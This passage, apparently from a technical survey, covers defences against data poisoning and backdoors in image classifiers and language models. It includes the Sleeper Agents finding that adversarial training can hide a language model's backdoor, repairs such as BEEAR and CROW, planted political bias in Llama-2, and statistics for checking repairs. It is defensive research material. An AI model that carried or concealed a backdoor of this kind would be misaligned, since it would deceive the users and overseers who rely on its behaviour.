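*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) found that making a network more resistant to altered inputs made it more vulnerable to backdoors. The weak-feature example suggests one reason. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on faint details that a small change could erase. A white patch is a large change to a few pixels, so the inner search cannot remove it when each pixel may change only slightly. The patch still reliably predicts the attacker's label, and the model has fewer competing features to use.

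The published review of the paper at NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, concluded more narrowly that resistant models rely on different features from ordinary ones, and therefore more readily pick up triggers that consistently accompany one class. One reviewer wrote that the experiments, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, "partly support" the claimed trade-off.

Later papers also conclude that the effect depends on which alterations the model learns to resist. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) compared several kinds and found that training on spatial alterations, which distort an image's geometry instead of its brightness, gave notable protection against the common patch triggers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises five studies and concludes that resistance to certain kinds of altered input may increase vulnerability to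 backdoors. An owner who adopts standard adversarial training for another reason, such as protecting a traffic-sign reader from tampered signs, should therefore not count it as protection against poisoned data.

### Training against simulated poison

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to targeted poisoning by having the training program attack its own model. For every batch, it does the following:

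1. It splits the batch at random into simulated poison and simulated targets. In the strongest version of the defence, about 75% of the images become poison.
2. It gives the targets a false label, the one that is most common among the poison images.
3. It slightly alters the poison images so that training on them would push the model towards the false label on the targets.
4. It trains the model on both groups with their original labels.

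The third step uses gradient matching, the method behind the truck-and-frog attack described earlier. A real attacker typically takes 250 optimisation steps to prepare the poisoned images and has to work on a substitute model. The defence takes only five because it can attack the actual model at its current stage of training.

Geiping and colleagues' method needs no trusted data, since the real training set may already contain poison. The method prevents an attack from succeeding, but the owner of a poisoned model could also use it to train a replacement from scratch when nobody can identify the poisoned examples.

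The defence was tested on classifiers for small images, against attackers who knew about it and prepared their poison on a model trained in the same way. Gradient matching succeeded in 18 of 20 trials against an undefended model trained from scratch and in none of 20 against a defended one. With so few trials, the true success rate against the defended model could still be as high as about 14%. Training against gradient matching also helped against other targeted attacks, including one whose success rate fell from 69.5% to 10%.

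In another test, the researchers retrained only the last layer of an existing network, on data in which 1% of the images were poisoned. The attack altered those images so that the network's internal representations of them surrounded its representation of the target.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 min |
| Standard adversarial training, limit of 8 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 min |
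| Standard adversarial training, limit of 16 | 5% | 58.98% | 43 min |
| Simulated poison, 25% of each batch | 90% | 91.24% | 31 min |
| Simulated poison, 75% of each batch | 10% | 88.64% | 40 min |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% | 9 min |

The strongest form of simulated poison lowered accuracy by three points, compared with 14 for the milder version of standard adversarial training. Both took about five times as long as undefended training. The last row shows a filter that discards images whose internal representations are statistical outliers, and it did better on all three measures. Filters work well against this attack because the altered images form a tight cluster, and the researchers also gave the filter the exact number of poisoned images. When they trained networks from scratch against gradient matching, simulated poison protected the model much better than filtering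 did.

A developer could also apply the defence once and publish the resulting model. Geiping and colleagues trained a base network against simulated poison, then retrained its last layer in the ordinary way on poisoned data. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 10% when the defence remained active during retraining.

Visible triggers required a different simulation. The researchers put a patch of 4 by 4 pixels on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and tried several ways of producing practice patches:

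| Practice patch used in training | Success of a random-looking trigger | Success of a logo trigger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 17 min |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 20 min |
| A patch optimised to do the most damage | 62.7% | 79.9% | about 6 hours |
| A piece of another training image | 25.8% | 25.6% | 17 min |

Pasting pieces of other images worked best overall and didn't require a search for the worst patch. It lowered clean accuracy by about half a point or less. Optimising the patch took roughly 22 times as long as undefended training and barely helped, probably because the worst patch is hard to find by gradient steps. Random noise protected mainly against triggers that looked like noise, so here too the perturbations used in training had to resemble the real attack.

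### Searching for a trigger and training it away

The procedures above all apply during training. An owner who has only a finished model and a small clean dataset can use a related method to repair it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, call theirs I-BAU. It starts from the observation that a backdoor trigger works on almost any input, whereas standard adversarial training finds a separate alteration for each one. I-BAU therefore searches for a single pattern δ that misleads the model on all n clean images at once:

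min over θ of [ max over δ of (1/n) × Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ], with the length of δ limited

The inner search looks for a pattern that raises the loss on the correct labels. It doesn't target a particular wrong label, because the owner doesn't know which one the attacker chose. The outer step then changes the parameters so that the model predicts the correct labels despite the pattern.

Simply alternating between the two steps worked erratically. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell slowly and varied widely. Zeng and colleagues explain that the usual way of finding a shared pattern adds up the patterns for individual images, which may cancel out. The usual parameter update also assumes that the search has found the worst pattern, although in practice it stops short. I-BAU instead accounts for how the pattern would shift as the parameters change:

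total gradient = direct effect of the parameters on the loss + effect through the change in δ

The second term keeps the program from adapting the model only to the pattern it has just found. Calculating this term exactly would be impractical for a large network, so I-BAU approximates it with a few rounds of an iterative method.

The researchers tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 classifiers for which they had poisoned 20% of the training data. The repair used 5,000 clean images.

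| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after | Clean accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, one target class (seven attacks) | 98.3–100% | 3.4–18.3% | 1.3–2.5 |
| One trigger that moves every class to the next | 85.0% | 10.5% | 6.0 |
| Seven triggers with seven target classes | 98.4% | 13.0% | 8.5 |

The chance level is about 10%, so many of these results are close to a complete repair. Fine-Pruning left the attack success rate at about 90% or higher for six of the seven attacks in the first row. On German traffic signs, I-BAU reduced the rate to 5.1% or less for all the single-trigger attacks, and clean accuracy rose slightly because the repair added clean training data.

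The CIFAR-10 results may overstate how well the method works in practice. Zeng and colleagues report the attack success rate at the point where the method had reduced the model's clean accuracy to about that of the best competing repair. This makes the comparison fair, but a model's owner has no competing result to use in deciding when to stop.

I-BAU can also work with less clean data, but the model loses more accuracy. With 2,500 clean images, I-BAU reduced one attack's success rate from 99.96% to 6.96%, and accuracy fell from 84.92% to 82.21%. With 100 images, the success rate fell to 4.00% and accuracy to 76.9%.

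The inner search adds little computation because the clean set is small. One pass over 5,000 images with ten inner steps and one parameter update requires 55,000 image gradients, plus the computation needed to correct for the changing pattern. The original training made 50 passes over 50,000 images, which is 2.5 million gradients, so a repair pass adds roughly 2%. In the single-target tests on CIFAR-10, I-BAU took an average of 6.8 seconds to bring the attack success rate below 20%, compared with 45 seconds for Fine-Pruning.

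The formula covers only triggers that add a fixed pattern of limited size to the input. Other triggers warp the image or replace an object in it. Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU also worked in case studies of such triggers.

### Language models: BEEAR and CROW

Words can only be changed in discrete steps, so a program cannot add a faint pattern to a sentence as it can to an image, and the number of possible trigger phrases is enormous. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training could hide a language model's backdoor without removing it. Later methods that work on the model's internal numbers have removed some backdoors but not others.

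In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that very different triggers shift a model's embeddings (the internal numbers that represent the text) in a fairly uniform way. Their repair therefore has the same two levels as I-BAU but searches for a shared shift in the embeddings instead of a pattern of pixels. The inner level searches for a shift that makes the model behave harmfully, and the outer level trains the model to behave safely even when that shift is applied.

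The owner doesn't need to know the trigger but must supply a small set of examples showing which behaviour to remove and which to keep. *BEEAR* reports that the method reduced attack success rates from over 95% to under 1% in some tests and from 47% to zero in another, without making the model less useful. *BEEAR* also recommends the repair as a routine precaution before a model's release, since it is designed to preserve the performance of models that have no backdoor. The method suits planted behaviour that the owner can recognise as harmful, but an owner who hasn't thought of a particular behaviour, such as a slight bias against one company, would have no examples of it to supply.

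In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) first simulate an unknown trigger and then train the model to stop producing the attacker's response to it. They report that the method needs no clean reference model and does little harm to general ability.

*CROW* (2024) repairs a model without trying to reconstruct the trigger's effect. It relies on the observation that a model's activations change smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs but fluctuate abnormally when a trigger is present. To smooth the changes between layers, it fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset with worst-case perturbations added to the embeddings.

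CROW did much worse in a test on planted opinions. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to give biased answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Particular words triggered some attacks, and the topic itself triggered others. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, scored how negative the answers were from 0 to 1, and the original model averaged 0.13. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

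| Attack that planted negative opinions | Negativity before CROW | Negativity after CROW | MMLU before CROW | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI, triggered by topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| VPI, with the biased text added to an ordinary answer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Plain fine-tuning on biased answers, triggered by topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| CBA, triggered by a combination of words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

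Each figure averages the three topics and four shares of poisoned data, from 5% to 100%. CROW brought bias from the weaker attacks close to the original level but had little effect on VPI, an attack that trains the model on biased answers written by GPT-4. It also removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU in the second row. Some models became more biased after the repair. When all the fine-tuning data about Biden was poisoned by adding biased text to ordinary answers, the negativity score rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

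Das and colleagues suggest that a topic trigger spreads its signal across the whole prompt, which may make the backdoor harder to isolate. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CROW worked against the plain fine-tuning attack, which also used topics as triggers. The strength of the attack probably matters too, because VPI planted a stronger bias.

The attacker in this study controlled the entire training process, which is a harder case than most data poisoning. But CROW also worked poorly when only 5% of the data was poisoned, which an outside attacker might manage in a small fine-tuning set. At that rate, it reduced VPI's negativity score from 0.51 to 0.40 for OpenAI and from 0.45 to 0.40 for Biden.

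Das and colleagues had more success with CleanGen, which leaves the poisoned model unchanged and checks its output against a clean model's during generation. When the poisoned model gives a word a suspiciously high probability, CleanGen uses the clean model's choice instead. This kept average negativity between 0.13 and 0.14 under every attack and preserved general ability. However, the owner needs a clean model and has to keep both in memory for as long as the poisoned one is in use.

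## Checking that the repair worked

A repaired model that passes a quick test with the trigger may still show the attacker's behaviour once in every fifty tries, or respond to a slightly different trigger. The repair may also have damaged abilities that nobody tested. An owner can run a series of checks for these problems, starting with the ones that take the least effort.

### Testing the known behaviour on fresh inputs

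The owner puts the trigger into new inputs, which neither the poisoned training nor the repair used, and counts how often the attacker's behaviour appears. If it never appears, the value of the result depends on the number of trials. When the true rate is p, the chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with the result, so the upper limit is the p that solves:

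(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a repaired model resists the attack in all n trials, the attack's true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded). The limit is therefore about 3% after 100 trials and 1% after 300, and a claim of "under 0.1%" takes 3,000. A single successful attack in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Yang and colleagues report attack success rates of 0% for OrthoPurify, which subtracts suspicious directions from the fine-tuned weights. Each result comes from 512 test images, so the true rates could be as high as 0.6%.

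The formula is valid only for independent trials. If an owner writes 300 prompts from one template, the model may pass or fail all of them for the same reason, which would make the effective number of trials much smaller. The limit also applies to a single attempt, so at a rate of 1%, an attacker who can make 32 independent attempts has a more than 25% chance of succeeding at least once.

A repaired model's attack success rate does not always have to fall to zero, because a clean model also gives some triggered inputs the attacker's label by mistake. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) accepted image classifiers as clean references if they gave the attacker's label to less than 5% of triggered images. The accepted models did so for 0.6% to 4.5% of them.

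The owner also needs the result of the same test from before the repair, because a low attack success rate afterward is weaker evidence that the repair worked if the rate was never high. In one set of 11 poisoned models that Xu and colleagues trained, the attack only partly worked on three, with success rates between 37% and 75%. Those three had normal accuracy on clean images, so only the trigger test revealed the difference.

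### Varying the trigger and the expected behaviour

Passing three hundred tests with one trigger puts a limit on the failure rate for that trigger only. The "James Bond" experiment described earlier showed that part of a trigger may be enough to produce the attacker's label. An owner should therefore also test fragments, misspellings, paraphrases and translations of a text trigger, and different sizes and positions of a visual one.

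Each variant needs its own trials. To claim with 95% confidence that 20 variants all have rates below 1%, the owner has to allow for 20 chances of a misleading pass. The owner can do this safely by dividing the permitted 5% by 20, which changes 3/n to about 6/n. Each variant then needs about 600 trials, or 12,000 in total. That is practical with an automatic check for a fixed phrase, but expensive if a person has to judge every answer.

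The scoring rule can also hide a failed repair. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the attacker's exact phrase, ignoring capitalisation, so their test would miss trigger shifting, where the trigger causes a different wrong answer. Counting correct answers on triggered inputs is safer, as is testing related behaviours, such as writing other kinds of unsafe code.

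Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, built an automatic search for inputs that reactivate a backdoor in a repaired image classifier. They retrained a copy of the repaired model on a few poisoned images until the backdoor returned. They then trained a small network to add a faint pattern to each image, so that the repaired model would respond to the altered image as the retrained copy responds to the original. The pattern could change each pixel by up to 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

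Adding these patterns to triggered CIFAR-10 images raised the attack success rate by about 66 percentage points on average across five repair methods. The patterns had little effect on images without the trigger or on clean models. When Min and colleagues applied patterns made for one repair method to models repaired with other methods, the attack succeeded 32.1% of the time on average.

The comparison with clean models is weaker than it looks. An earlier version of the search found patterns that also fooled clean models, so Min and colleagues added a penalty for patterns that worked on a model whose backdoor they had removed using the real trigger. This penalty favoured patterns that would probably fail on clean models. Still, the results show that a repaired classifier can stop responding to the original trigger but still respond to a closely related one.

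### Measuring clean performance on several tasks

A model can pass the trigger test even if the repair has ruined its accuracy. In an early version of their experiments, Xu and colleagues recorded several repairs by Adversarial Neuron Pruning as successes although the models' accuracy had fallen to 10%, the level of random guessing. They now also require an image classifier's accuracy after the repair to be within 20 percentage points of its accuracy before.

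A repair can also damage a model without removing the backdoor. Yang and colleagues applied the same pruning method to a backdoored LLaVA model that answered questions about images. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 70.18 to 0.13, but the attack still worked 99.02% of the time. The method worked better on a second LLaVA model, which was poisoned by the same type of attack but trained to write captions. There it reduced the attack success rate from 81.64% to 25.20% and improved the captions.

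The owner should test the tasks that users rely on, a broad benchmark, and safety behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, which some repairs weaken. Reading some of the outputs also helps. Yang and colleagues measured captions with CIDEr, which scores their overlap with captions written by people. Qwen3-VL scored lower than LLaVA even before any repair, partly because its captions are longer than the human-written ones. A repair that only changed a model's style could lower such a score without making the captions less accurate.

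Small differences may also be noise. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

√(s × (1 − s) / n)

The standard error of a 70% score on 2,000 questions is about one percentage point. Using the same questions before and after the repair makes the comparison more precise, because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in scores.

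### Comparing the model with a never-poisoned twin

A repair can lower clean performance for reasons unrelated to the poison. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can erase some of what any model has learned, and pruning can remove useful neurons from a model that never had a backdoor. Even a precise measurement of the drop therefore doesn't show how much of it came from removing the poison. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues apply the same repair to a matching model that was never poisoned. They call that model's drop in clean performance the tare, after the weight of the empty container that a shopkeeper subtracts when weighing goods.

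The comparison uses four scores, one for each model before and after the repair:

- The reported cost is the poisoned model's loss.
- The tare is the twin's loss.
- The interaction is the reported cost minus the tare, or how much more the poisoned model lost.

Xu and colleagues measured these quantities for CIFAR-10 classifiers with a patch trigger, using 11 training seeds and BackdoorBench, a widely used toolkit for comparing backdoor attacks and defences. The toolkit doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so these twins' training data included up to ten poisoned images. Losses in the table are in percentage points of accuracy, and a negative loss is a gain.

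| Repair | Poisoned model's loss | Twin's loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | +0.88 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | +4.01 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Average of seven methods | 2.34 | 1.98 | +0.36 |

Averaged over seven methods, the twins lost almost as much as the poisoned models, although they had no working backdoor to remove. They lost more with I-BAU. The average excludes an eighth method, which ruined the twins.

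The amount of clean data used in the repair also affects how much accuracy the twin loses. In another of their experiments, Fine-Pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the repair used 1% of the clean training data, and by 0.28 points when it used all of that data. Accuracy losses from papers that used different amounts of clean data are therefore not comparable.

Unfinished training can even make a repair look beneficial. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the final model. For three of its 16 attacks, BackdoorBench scheduled the first reduction for the end of the run, so it never took effect. Fine-tuning these models partly completed their training. For one of the three attacks, fine-tuning and two related repairs raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule,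 the same repairs lowered it by 0.78 points. They also read 48 papers that propose defences and found two that relied on such gains to claim that their method did not reduce accuracy.

### The cost measured on Qwen2.5-7B

Xu and colleagues also ran an exploratory test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model with about 7 billion parameters. They repeated the whole experiment with eight independent seeds. For each seed, they did the following:

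1. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 instructions, 200 of which paired a rare string of characters with a fixed response.
2. They trained a twin in the same way, with the unaltered originals of those 200 examples.
3. They repaired both models by further fine-tuning and, separately, by removing 20% of the MLP channels and then fine-tuning. Both repairs used newly drawn clean examples.
4. They measured general ability with 2,000 MMLU questions and the backdoor with 100 triggered prompts.

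The backdoor's success rate fell to 5% or less in 14 of the 16 repairs. In those 14, the poisoned models lost an average of 11.46 MMLU points (95% confidence interval 8.94 to 13.97). Their clean twins lost about 10.1 points under the same procedure, so most of the damage would have happened to a clean model too. The difference between the two losses, 1.37 points, is the interaction.

Xu and colleagues do not interpret the 1.37 points as the effect of removing the backdoor, because a poisoned model may start with a lower score than its twin, and this gap can affect how much the repair lowers each score. They tested this on image classifiers that contained no backdoor. A model trained with 3% of its images mislabelled started 1.21 points below its twin, and repairs lowered its score by 0.65 points less than the twin's. When they weakened the model by training it on less data, repairs lowered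 its score by about 0.25 points more than the twin's, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. An interaction can therefore arise without any poison, and its sign may depend on why the model started lower.

The 1.37 figure is also statistically fragile. Its confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 2.23, but neither repair produced a clear interaction on its own. The average of the two is more precise because a high value for one repair tended to accompany a low value for the other. If that pattern was a coincidence and the two values vary independently, the interval widens to −0.31 to 3.05, which includes zero.

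The 11.46-point drop is also not typical of repairing a language model. Xu and colleagues chose settings strong enough to remove this backdoor and describe them as unsuitable for actual use. On one seed, they tried 17 fine-tuning settings, and the smallest drop among those that removed the backdoor was 5.43 points.

Training an exact twin requires knowing which examples were poisoned, and an owner who knows this and has the resources to train the twin could use it instead of the repaired model. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the poisoned model with any clean model of the same architecture and training recipe. For four repairs with stable results, including fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, this substitute introduced an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points. For Adversarial Neuron Pruning, I-BAU and two others, the error was 1.58 to 6.79 points, so the owner would have to average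 over several clean models.

### Re-poisoning the repaired model

The Gaussian-noise test detects only traces of noise that the tester planted. An owner who knows the trigger can look for remains of the actual attack by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and measuring how quickly the poisoned behaviour returns. The owner repeats this with different numbers of examples, plots the results as a curve, and then discards the copies.

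Min and colleagues applied this test to image classifiers. They retrained each repaired model for five passes over 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. These included less than 1% as many poisoned images as the original attack, or fewer than 25 when that attack had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10. All the ordinary repair methods they tested had reduced the attack success rate to a low level, but it rose quickly during retraining in every case. On average, it rose to about 82% in models repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning and about 85% in those repaired with a fine-tuning method called FST.

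One repair resisted re-poisoning much better. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored model on images that contained the real trigger and were correctly labeled. For ResNet-18 with 5% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate was 1.34% after this repair and 2.22% after re-poisoning. They consider the repair impractical because defenders rarely know the exact trigger. However, an owner who has already found the poisoned images could correct their labels and fine-tune the model on them.

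To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored one in varying proportions. For most repairs, the attack success rate exceeded 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair that used the real trigger, the rate stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. They conclude that most repairs stop as soon as the attack no longer works, which leaves the weights where a little training can move them back.

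The researchers' own repair method, Path-Aware Minimization, tries to move the model's weights further from the backdoored ones. At each step, it computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights, where the backdoor is more active, and applies that gradient to the current model. The method uses a trigger reconstructed from the model. After re-poisoning, the attack success rate averaged 4.55% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it averaged 7.48%, and the repair had lowered accuracy on clean data by almost five percentage points.

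Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, re-poisoning repaired models with 10 to 500 examples. As few as 50 examples restored high attack success in models repaired by Fine-Pruning and by CLP, which removes channels with unusually large weights. The rate rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. Fine-Pruning's result is better evidence of a backdoor returning than CLP's, because Fine-Pruning had lowered the attacks' success rates to 0.59% and 3.71% before re-poisoning, while CLP had left them at 50% to 60%.

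### Whether a quick return shows leftover structure

A backdoor may return quickly because the repair left most of it in place, or because any model of that kind can learn it from a few examples. The second explanation is plausible for large models, since ten examples compromised an open-weight model in the earlier demonstration.

To tell the two apart, the owner can re-poison a never-poisoned twin with the same examples, learning rate and number of steps:

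| Return in the repaired model | Learning in the twin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | The repair left part of the backdoor in place |
| Fast | Equally fast | The backdoor is easy to learn, and the test can't detect leftovers |
| Slow | Equally slow | No sign of leftovers |
| Slow | Fast | The repair has made the model resist this trigger |

Ideally, the twin should go through the repair first, because pruning and fine-tuning can themselves change how quickly a model learns.

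Min and colleagues also tested clean models, whose attack success rate stayed low after the same retraining. This is good evidence that the ordinary repairs left something behind in their image classifiers. The comparison is less informative about the repair that used the real trigger, because that repair taught the model to give correct answers despite the trigger. The model may resist re-poisoning because of that training, not because every trace of the backdoor has gone.

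Yang and colleagues found that OrthoPurify resists re-poisoning better than Fine-Pruning does, but they report no results for a clean model, so we can't tell how either repaired model compares with one that was never poisoned. A clean LLaVA model might also learn the backdoor from 50 poisoned examples. That is a sixth of the roughly 300 used in their original attack, a much larger share than in the test by Min and colleagues.

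Some separate evidence suggests that traces of the backdoor remain in these models. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the weight change along the suspected backdoor directions remained after each repair. At most 17% remained after OrthoPurify and at least 93% after the other methods. However, OrthoPurify removes exactly those directions, so this measure inherently favours it.

An owner without a twin could re-poison one copy of the repaired model with the original trigger and another with a new trigger of the same kind. If the model relearns the original trigger much faster than it learns the new one, it has probably kept part of the original behaviour. The two triggers would have to be about equally easy to learn, which the owner could check on any clean model of the same type.

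Leftover structure is more dangerous if the owner plans to keep training the model on outside data. If fewer than 25 poisoned images can restore the backdoor, the owner has to screen later training data more strictly than for a model that never had a backdoor.

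## The remedies side by side and how to choose among them

The checks in the previous section can show whether one repair worked, but not whether another would have worked better or required fewer resources. Separate studies rarely settle this, because they use different models, attacks and definitions of recovery. Thota and Nilizadeh tried a version of each of the five remedies on the same poisoned models, so their study is the closest thing to a direct comparison.

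### One test of all five remedies

They fine-tuned nine summarization models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six datasets of news, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data and came from four attacks without a trigger: the three described earlier and one that adds toxic language to the summaries. The table averages the results over models, datasets and attacks. ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, runs from 0 to 1.

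| Remedy | Recovery rate | Change in ROUGE-1 | Minutes | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 100% | 0.000 | 18 | 4–5 GB |
| Gradient ascent after DataInf | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 | 2–3 GB |
| SISA with ten shards | 76.1% | −0.010 | 22 | about 18 GB |
| Selective pruning | 70.0% | −0.017 | 8 | not reported |
| Gradient ascent after TracIn | 68.0% | −0.012 | 35 | about 3 GB, plus checkpoints |
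| "Adversarial training" | 59.0% | −0.013 | 25 | not reported |

TracIn also needed 40% more storage for its checkpoints.

Retraining removed more of the poisoned behaviour than any other remedy, and it was faster than SISA, TracIn with unlearning, and adversarial training. Gradient ascent was only four minutes faster than retraining, and pruning was ten minutes faster.

These results contradict two claims cited earlier from the paper's introduction. The first is that gradient ascent works better than exact retraining, but in the table retraining recovers almost 15 points more. The earlier suggestion that retraining did worse because the model relearned missed poison is therefore unnecessary. The second claim is that the repair takes a quarter to a sixth as long as retraining, but it takes 14 minutes, which is 78% of retraining's 18. Computing the influence scores takes another 14 minutes,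 so a first repair takes 28 minutes, more than one and a half times as long as retraining.

### Problems with the figures

The 100% for retraining is surprising, because the detector missed some of the poison. Thota and Nilizadeh checked only the 20% of training examples with the highest influence. For one model and attack, these examples included 86% of the poison, yet the reported recall after the checks is 93%. Recall normally means the share of all the poison that a detector finds, so here it could be at most 86%. The 93% is probably the share found among the selected examples, which would make the overall share 0.86 × 0.93, or 80%. On this reading, the detector found between 60% and 80% of the poison, depending on the model and attack.

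If so, 2% to 4% of the data used for retraining was still poisoned. That may have been too little to matter, since 5% poison had only a slight effect in the same researchers' earlier study. But the table lists exactly 100.0% for each of the four attacks and a ROUGE change of exactly zero. Thota and Nilizadeh call retraining an upper bound on recovery, so they may have scored the other remedies against the retrained model, which would make its 100% true by definition.

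SISA scored lower than full retraining, even though retraining every affected shard without the detected examples is also exact unlearning and should leave no more of their influence behind. A possible reason is that each shard's model was trained on only a tenth of the data. A weak summarizer may get facts or sentiment wrong even without poisoning, and the scoring would count those mistakes as poisoned behaviour.

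In the table, "adversarial training" means gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, and confidence regularisation, which discourages overconfident outputs. It doesn't include training on misleading inputs, the procedure described earlier, so the 59.0% doesn't show how well that would have worked. The pruning method was also simple, removing the 5% of neurons that responded most to the detected poison, and more careful methods might do better.

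Recovery rates for gradient ascent vary within the paper. The rate is 85.3% in the comparison but 90.5% in a later test with the same models, datasets and share of poisoned data. Under attacks designed to evade the defence, it is 78% to 82% in the introduction and 89% to 91% in the results. Differences of about five points may therefore mean little. Gradient ascent leads SISA by more than that, but pruning and TracIn are only two points apart.

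The 18-minute average is also too low to cover all nine models. Five of them are large language models, which the paper says take several hours to retrain. Even if each of those took only two hours and the other four took no time, the average would be 67 minutes. The times in the table probably come from the smaller models alone.

Another passage gives a time of 30 to 40 minutes for gradient ascent instead of 14. That estimate assumes 50 passes over about 1,000 poisoned examples, or 50,000 gradients, but the stated settings allow at most 50 steps of 16 examples each, or 800 gradients. The two times may describe different procedures.

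### When unlearning becomes cheaper than retraining

Influence scores can make the first repair expensive, but an owner who can reuse them pays for them only once. Let I be the cost of computing the scores, U the cost of one unlearning run and R the cost of one retraining run. After n repairs, unlearning has cost I + nU and retraining has cost nR. If R is larger than U, unlearning is cheaper once:

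n > I / (R − U)

With the figures from Thota and Nilizadeh, this is 14 / (18 − 14) = 3.5, so unlearning takes less total time than retraining from the fourth repair on. After three repairs, unlearning has taken 56 minutes and retraining 54. After four, unlearning has taken 70 minutes and retraining 72.

For their larger models, the scores took about three hours and each unlearning run about eight minutes. They give retraining time only as "several hours", so the result depends on what that means:

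| Retraining time | I / (R − U) | Unlearning is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 180 / 112 = 1.6 | the second repair |
| 3 hours | 180 / 172 = 1.05 | the second repair |
| 4 hours | 180 / 232 = 0.8 | the first repair |

This comparison assumes that the owner can retrain without computing the scores, for instance by discarding everything from a suspect source. If both remedies need the scores to find the forget set, computing them adds the same time to each, and gradient ascent on the smaller models saves four minutes from the first repair onwards.

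The calculation also assumes that the owner can reuse the scores. That holds when trying several thresholds on the same model and data. If each new attack arrives in a new dataset, the owner has to compute new scores each time, and unlearning never saves time because every repair of a smaller model takes 28 minutes, compared with 18 for retraining. Unlearning also always takes longer than retraining if an unlearning run takes 30 minutes or more, because U is then larger than R.

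An owner might also try unlearning first and retrain only if it fails. If unlearning works with probability p, the expected computing time is U + (1 − p)R, not counting the scores and the checks. This is less than R when p is greater than U/R. For the smaller models, unlearning would have to work at least 78% of the time. For a large model that takes three hours to retrain, 5% would be enough. However, the owner must be able to recognise a failed repair, because the damage from a poisoned model that passes the checks could far outweigh the few hours of computing saved.

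### The same choice for image classifiers

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* reports timings for retraining, SISA and two approximate methods on image classifiers. The experiments removed random, unpoisoned images, so the results show how long each method takes and how much accuracy it loses, but not whether it repairs a poisoned model.

Their influence-based method changes the parameters in one step instead of training against the forget set. Reversing the parameter shift in Koh and Liang's formula for the whole forget set gives:

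new parameters = old parameters + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × sum of the forget set's gradients

Here n is the number of training examples and H the Hessian. The researchers approximate the product with H⁻¹ iteratively. The second approximate method, Fisher unlearning, adds random noise to each parameter, scaled according to how sensitive the model's predictions are to that parameter.

| Procedure | MNIST time | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
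|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train one model on all the data | 167 s | 98.98% | 1,782 s | 95.27% |
| Train three SISA shards on all the data | 147 s | 98.91% | 1,745 s | 94.63% |
| Remove 10% by influence | 32 s | 95.53% | 111 s | 94.02% |
| Remove 10% by Fisher unlearning | 131 s | 14.3% | 1,055 s | 10.0% |

Retraining without the removed images took 102 to 154 seconds on MNIST and 1,539 seconds in the matching CIFAR-10 test, with almost no loss of accuracy. Influence-based removal was about 14 times faster than retraining in its best CIFAR-10 run. SISA would save time only if some shards needed no retraining, but poison scattered at random usually reaches every shard.

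The 111-second run is the best of several. With other settings, removing the same share of CIFAR-10 took 256 to 1,055 seconds and left accuracy at 52% to 86%. An owner who needs four or five attempts to find good settings could lose most of the time saved.

The influence formula in the paper also has a minus sign, which would increase the weight of the examples instead of removing them. If the code contained the same error, the accuracy figures would be for the wrong update, although the times would hardly change.

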